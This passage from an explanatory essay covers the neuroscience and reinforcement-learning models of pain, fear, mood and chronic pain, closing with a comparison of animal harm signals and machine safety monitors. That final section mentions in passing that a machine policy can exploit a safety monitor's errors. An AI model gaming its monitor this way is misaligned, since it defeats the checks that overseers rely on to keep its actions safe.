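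In the placebo group, people learned faster from pain (typical learning rate 0.72) than from its absence (0.32). At these rates, if someone expects pain with a probability of 0.2, one burn raises that to about 0.78, and it takes four painless trials to bring it back below 0.2. In brain scans, errors from unexpected pain appeared in regions below the cortex and in limbic areas, which deal with emotion, while errors from unexpected relief appeared in the frontal and parietal cortex.

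These results suggest separate systems for learning about threat and safety, although a single system with two learning rates could also explain them. Levodopa and naltrexone both raised the learning rate for avoided pain to about the level for received pain, which barely changed. Levodopa's effect suggests that dopamine, best known for its role in reward, also helps people learn that something is safe. Naltrexone's effect is harder to explain, because the drug blocks opioid receptors and should have slowed this learning if opioids support it. Neither drug changed how often people received pain or how the brain encoded prediction errors.

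Siri Leknes and Irene Tracey argued in a 2008 review that pain and pleasure involve overlapping brain circuits, and that dopamine and the body's opioids contribute to both. But overlap on a brain scan is weak evidence of a shared signal, because each point on the scan averages over many cells, and neighbouring cells could carry separate signals for reward and harm.

### Threat signals in the tail of the striatum

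The best candidate for a separate danger signal in dopamine comes from neurons that connect to the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, review experiments in which these neurons respond to threats and unfamiliar objects but not to rewards. Mice typically approach a new object, retreat and approach again. Dopamine in this part of the striatum rises when they start to retreat, but not as they approach.

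This timing is puzzling, because the object is just as near on the way in as on the way out. Mahajan and Seymour simulated an animal with two values for the same place, one neutral and one that starts out strongly negative near the object. The animal's belief about whether it is under threat determines how much each value counts. The animal approaches while its belief in a threat is low. Near the object, it receives threatening signals 90 per cent of the time, so the belief grows until the negative value dominates and the animal retreats. Farther away, it receives these signals only 10 per cent of the time, so the belief fades and the animal tries again. When the simulation used only the negative value, predicted threat was high on both the approach and the retreat, which does not match the recordings.

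Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the two values correspond to two types of cell in the tail. Experiments by Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues support part of this idea. Removing one type of cell reduced avoidance in mice, and removing the other increased it. The evidence on how each type changes with experience is mixed.

A rival interpretation is that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals surprising actions, whether or not there is any danger. Greenstreet and colleagues found that this dopamine signal declined as mice settled into a habit in a task without threats. Mahajan and Seymour try to explain both this decline and the response to danger in one framework, in which the animal pays a penalty for departing from its usual policy. The penalty shrinks as a habit forms, which reproduces the decline. If they are right, the signal reflects both danger and unfamiliar action, and an observer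 would need to know the situation to tell which had caused a rise.

Separate values can also be hard to recombine. In another simulation, an animal that wanted two juices equally had to choose a left or a right path. The best it could do was worth 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right. But an animal that learned each juice's value separately and then averaged them scored both paths at 5. Each value was calculated as if the animal would go on to pursue that juice alone, which it could not do for both at once. MaxPain's best-case gains and worst-case losses have a similar flaw. Mahajan and Seymour's remedy replaces the best case with a soft average like the one in soft Deep MaxPain. The separate values then combine correctly, as long as the animal's overall goal combines the separate rewards by a matching rule.

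### Mood as a slow evaluator

Threat signals rise and fall within seconds, while a mood can last for days and affect unrelated decisions. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a gambling experiment in which people repeatedly rated their happiness. Their ratings depended less on total winnings than on whether recent results had been better than expected, with the latest results counting most. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played on their phones.

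Mood seems to track whether things are turning out better or worse than predicted, whereas a standard agent's overall evaluator estimates how good the future will be. Someone in a good position can therefore be in a bad mood if things are going worse than they predicted. Mood is still an evaluator in the broad sense, because it combines gains and losses of every kind.

Eldar and colleagues argue that mood speeds up learning when many things change together. Let m be mood, v the expected reward from one source, r the reward received and η a learning rate:

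m ← m + η [ (r − v) − m ]

v ← v + η [ r + f m − v ]

Here f sets how strongly mood affects the animal's perception of the reward. Suppose rain doubles the fruit on every tree from 5 to 10, and an animal visits the trees one by one with η at 0.2 and f at 1. After the first tree, it raises its estimate for that tree from 5 to 6. By the tenth tree, its mood has risen to 4.3, so the fruit seems better than it is and a single visit raises the estimate to about 6.9. The animal adjusts faster without working out that it rained.

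The same mechanism can mislead. In one experiment, people played two games with slot machines and won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune in between. The machines in the two games paid out at similar rates, but among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines from the second game and losers preferred those from the first. Strong feedback between mood and perceived reward can also make mood swing. A good mood makes rewards seem larger and raises expectations, so ordinary rewards disappoint when the mood levels off.

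Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed the other main account in 2022. They treat mood as a running average of advantage, which is how much better the agent's actions are than what it would typically do in the same situation. Suppose a robot expects 5 points from a route and gets 8, then learns that the other route would have given it 12. On the first account, the prediction error of +3 improves mood. On the second, mood falls if the robot usually picks each route half the time, because its average would be 10 points and its choice was 2 points worse. In this account, mood also speeds up learning, but by changing how the agent adjusts its policy rather than how it perceives rewards.

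On either account, mood is a poor alarm because it reflects past surprises without identifying which place or action caused them. But it might adjust an alarm. Eldar and colleagues note that stressed rats and people react to unpleasant outcomes as if they were worse than they are.

### Weighting fear by uncertainty

Dayan and colleagues' weight ω can also describe fear. Mahajan asks whether animals should keep that weight fixed, and proposes that they raise it when outcomes are uncertain. In the full model, which he developed with three other researchers, an instrumental system learns ordinary Q-values from rewards and punishments together. A fear system learns a second value, V_p(s), from punishments alone. The tendency to take an action is

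(1 − ω) × advantage of the action + ω × V_p(s), if the action is a withdrawal

(1 − ω) × advantage of the action, otherwise

Suppose crossing the landing is worth 2 points more to the delivery robot than backing away, and V_p on the landing is 3. Backing away is the stronger tendency when 3ω > 2(1 − ω), that is, when ω is above 0.4. The prediction of pain is separate from the sum of rewards, so a larger prize can't remove it, though a large enough prize can still outweigh it.

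To make ω flexible, the program keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of recent prediction errors, whether good or bad. It then sets ω to κΩ, capped at 1. With κ at 6.5, an average error of 0.1 gives an ω of 0.65, and the robot backs away. Once the average error has fallen to 0.05, ω is 0.33 and the robot crosses.

The researchers tested this in a grid where the goal earned 1 point, each painful square subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten was random. They counted pain and steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. Raising a fixed ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced pain but required more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures, because it lost track of the goal and each episode continued until it got there. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 because the random moves always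 left some surprise.

Other mazes showed how a fixed fear weight, ω, can affect learning. In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1 behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the larger reward was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. With more fear, the agent visited the painful arm less, and knowledge of the larger reward spread less far back along the route. In a maze with three routes, fear reduced pain up to an ω of about 0.7 and increased it beyond that. When the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 adapted poorly, while the agent with a flexible ω found the new location.

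The comparison favors the flexible agent in some ways. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each maze, and claim only that good settings exist. In the main test they compared it with agents using fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so a fixed weight near 0.42 might have done about as well. The agents had also learned beforehand which moves counted as withdrawals, by practising in the same maze with only punishments. The researchers treat this practice as a stand-in for evolution, but a robot would need a safe place to practise.

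Another limitation is that V_p and Ω both start at zero in the grid worlds, so the agent has no fear until it has been hurt, and an unexpected reward raises ω as much as unexpected pain does.

### The jellyfish experiment

To look for flexible fear in people, the researchers had 28 volunteers wear virtual-reality headsets that showed them jellyfish in four colors. On each of 240 trials, the volunteer either reached out to touch the jellyfish or pulled the hand back, and then might receive a painful electric shock.

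| Jellyfish | Trials 1–120 | Trials 121–240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touching is right | Touching is right |
| 2 | Withdrawing is right | Withdrawing is right |
| 3 | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Touching is right |
| 4 | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Withdrawing is right |

The right response still led to a shock 20 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 80 per cent. Someone who always responded correctly would get about 66 shocks and someone who guessed would get 120. The volunteers averaged 89.

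If fear favors withdrawal, people should withdraw too often from jellyfish they ought to touch, and should withdraw faster than they reach out. Both effects should shrink once the outcomes become more predictable. The direct measures of behavior showed no significant effect for any of these predictions. The bias towards withdrawing in the first half came closest to significance (p = 0.0504), while the predicted decline in that bias was far from significant (p = 0.76). Overall, people touched the jellyfish more often than they withdrew.

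Model comparisons support the theory. The researchers fitted four models to the choices: simple learning, learning with a constant preference for one response, and two versions that added fear, one with a fixed ω and one with a flexible ω. The flexible version predicted the data best, both with and without reaction times. Adding the constant preference improved the fit most, followed by replacing the fixed ω with a flexible one. Fitting models can reveal a pattern that simple averages miss, because the models separate fear from random exploration. But uncertainty only fell during the session, so anything else that weakened withdrawal over time, such as getting used to the shocks, could have produced a similar result. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

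They also concede that a separate fear system may not be necessary, since greater sensitivity to punishment might have much the same effect. They prefer the fear system partly because its brain circuits are better known and partly because it keeps a memory of punishment that rewards can't overwrite. The jellyfish task could in principle help to decide between the two explanations. Greater sensitivity to shocks would make both kinds of correct response more likely without favoring withdrawal, so a clear bias toward withdrawal would count against the simpler explanation.

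### Brief pain and lasting pain

Fear predicts pain, but pain also continues after an injury, when withdrawing can no longer prevent the injury. *Phasic and tonic pain serve distinct functions during adaptive behaviour* (Tong, Denison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brief and lasting pain have different functions. People walked around a virtual forest and picked pineapples for money. Green pineapples gave a brief shock to the hand that grasped them, and yellow ones were harmless.

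In the first experiment, with 25 people, stronger shocks led people to pick fewer green pineapples and to walk farther for yellow ones. Sweating responses suggested that anticipating pain and feeling it are partly separate. The response when people looked at a green pineapple matched how much the shock influenced their choices, while the response when the shock came matched how painful they said the shock was.

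In the second experiment, 31 people also wore an inflated cuff that caused a continuous ache in the other arm during half of the blocks. The ache slowed average hand speed from 1.01 to 0.99 and reduced the harvest from 18.2 to 17.9 pineapples a minute. Both drops were about 2 per cent and were significant in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. The ache did not change how often people chose painful fruit.

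Tong and colleagues explain the slowing as a trade-off between effort and time. An action that takes time T requires effort C ÷ T and forgoes R̄T in other rewards, where R̄ is the average rate of reward. The sum of the two is smallest when T = √(C ÷ R̄). With C at 4 and R̄ at 1, the best time is 2 seconds. If an injury makes the same movement take more effort, raising C to 9, the best time is 3 seconds. Lasting pain would then act like an increase in C, and the resulting slowdown would save energy and protect the injured part. Distraction could also explain a slowdown this small, and the experiment did not include a noticeable but painless continuous sensation for comparison.

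Other animals seem to become more wary when injured. Robyn Crook and colleagues reported in 2014 that injured squid began defending themselves earlier when fish approached, and that squid given an anaesthetic when they were injured survived less often. The foraging task may have missed such an effect because a mild shock from a pineapple poses little threat to a person with a sore arm.

### When avoidance hides recovery

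An animal can't observe directly whether an injury has healed. Mahajan therefore models recovery as a partially observable decision problem, in which the agent has to infer its true state from signals such as pain. This explains why people prod a sore spot even though it hurts.

Suppose someone with a sprained ankle thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has healed. Going for a run would gain 10 points if the ankle has healed and lose 10 if it hasn't. A careful test step hurts 20 per cent of the time on a healed ankle and 90 per cent of the time on an injured one. If the step doesn't hurt, which happens 45 per cent of the time, the chance that the ankle has healed rises to 89 per cent, and running becomes worth about 7.8 points on average. The test is therefore worth about 3.5 points before counting the pain it causes. If a painful step loses 2 points, the average loss is 1.1, so the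 test is still worthwhile.

If the person dreads the pain more, so that a painful step counts as a loss of 7 points, the average loss is 3.85 points and testing the ankle is no longer worthwhile. The ankle may then heal completely without the person finding out. Mahajan uses this restricted information to explain how pain can become chronic. The explanation adds a mathematical account to the fear-avoidance model, an older theory in which fear of movement prolongs disability.

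His fear-weighting model leads to a different explanation, that the brain fails to turn fear down when the world becomes more predictable. In one simulation, an agent could escape a painful place by moving. Fear with a fixed weight often kept it still, whereas a flexible weight let it leave. The researchers infer that treatment should help patients learn which outcomes they can control, not just try to reduce their fear.

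The two models treat uncertainty differently. A person who never puts weight on the ankle has few surprises, so a running average of prediction errors would fall and fear would fade, even though the person knows no more about the ankle than before. An agent that measures uncertainty by recent surprise can therefore mistake a lack of evidence for knowledge, while one that tracks its beliefs would still be unsure.

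### Animals and machine monitors compared

| | Animals | Machine monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm signal | Damage-sensing nerves, inherited triggers such as looming shapes, and learned cues | Sensors, recorded failures and human labels chosen by a designer |
| Horizon | Several at once, from a fraction of a second to weeks | Usually one, set by a discount factor or a number of steps |
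| Route to action | Reflexes, a bias towards withdrawing or freezing, and slower movement | A penalty, a weighted vote, a veto or a hand-over |
| Adjustment | Hunger, past threats, control over outcomes and perhaps uncertainty | A limit or multiplier, often tuned for each task |
| Typical failure | A built-in response that doesn't suit the situation, or avoidance that outlasts the danger | Missing unfamiliar dangers, forgetting rare ones, or a policy that exploits the monitor's errors |

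The source of the signal affects who is harmed by the first mistakes. Evolution shaped an animal's inherited triggers through the deaths of other animals, so a mouse can flee from a looming shape that has never hurt it. A safety critic trained in a simulator can also recognize dangers before it meets them in the real world, but only dangers that the simulator includes.

Animals respond to danger over more than one timescale, whereas a safety critic has a single horizon. A mouse can flee from a hawk now and avoid the same spot for days. Few of the machine designs have a counterpart to lasting pain. A robot with a worn bearing could move more slowly until someone repaired it, but it would gain less from rest than an animal does because it doesn't heal.

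The two ways of choosing an action differ most in what they evaluate. In the fear-weighting model, V_p depends on the state and strengthens whichever moves count as withdrawals. The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of a particular action in that state. Suppose a door swings towards the delivery robot with a stairwell right behind it. A built-in withdrawal response would send the robot down the stairs, but an accurate critic would rate that move as dangerous. The built-in response needs less learning and is quicker to compute, which matters more to an animal that may not survive its first encounter with a threat.

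The designs are most alike in how they adjust. When recent events have been hard to predict, Hu and colleagues' driving program hands over to an expert sooner, much as the flexible ω gives fear more weight. Both could react to harmless novelty and become less cautious in a dangerous place where nothing surprising has happened lately.

Animals and machines can both keep avoiding something that has become safe, as the sprained ankle and the repaired landing show. Machines can also exploit a monitor's errors, and people do something similar when they take a painkiller to run on an injured ankle, since the drug reduces the pain signal but doesn't heal the damage.
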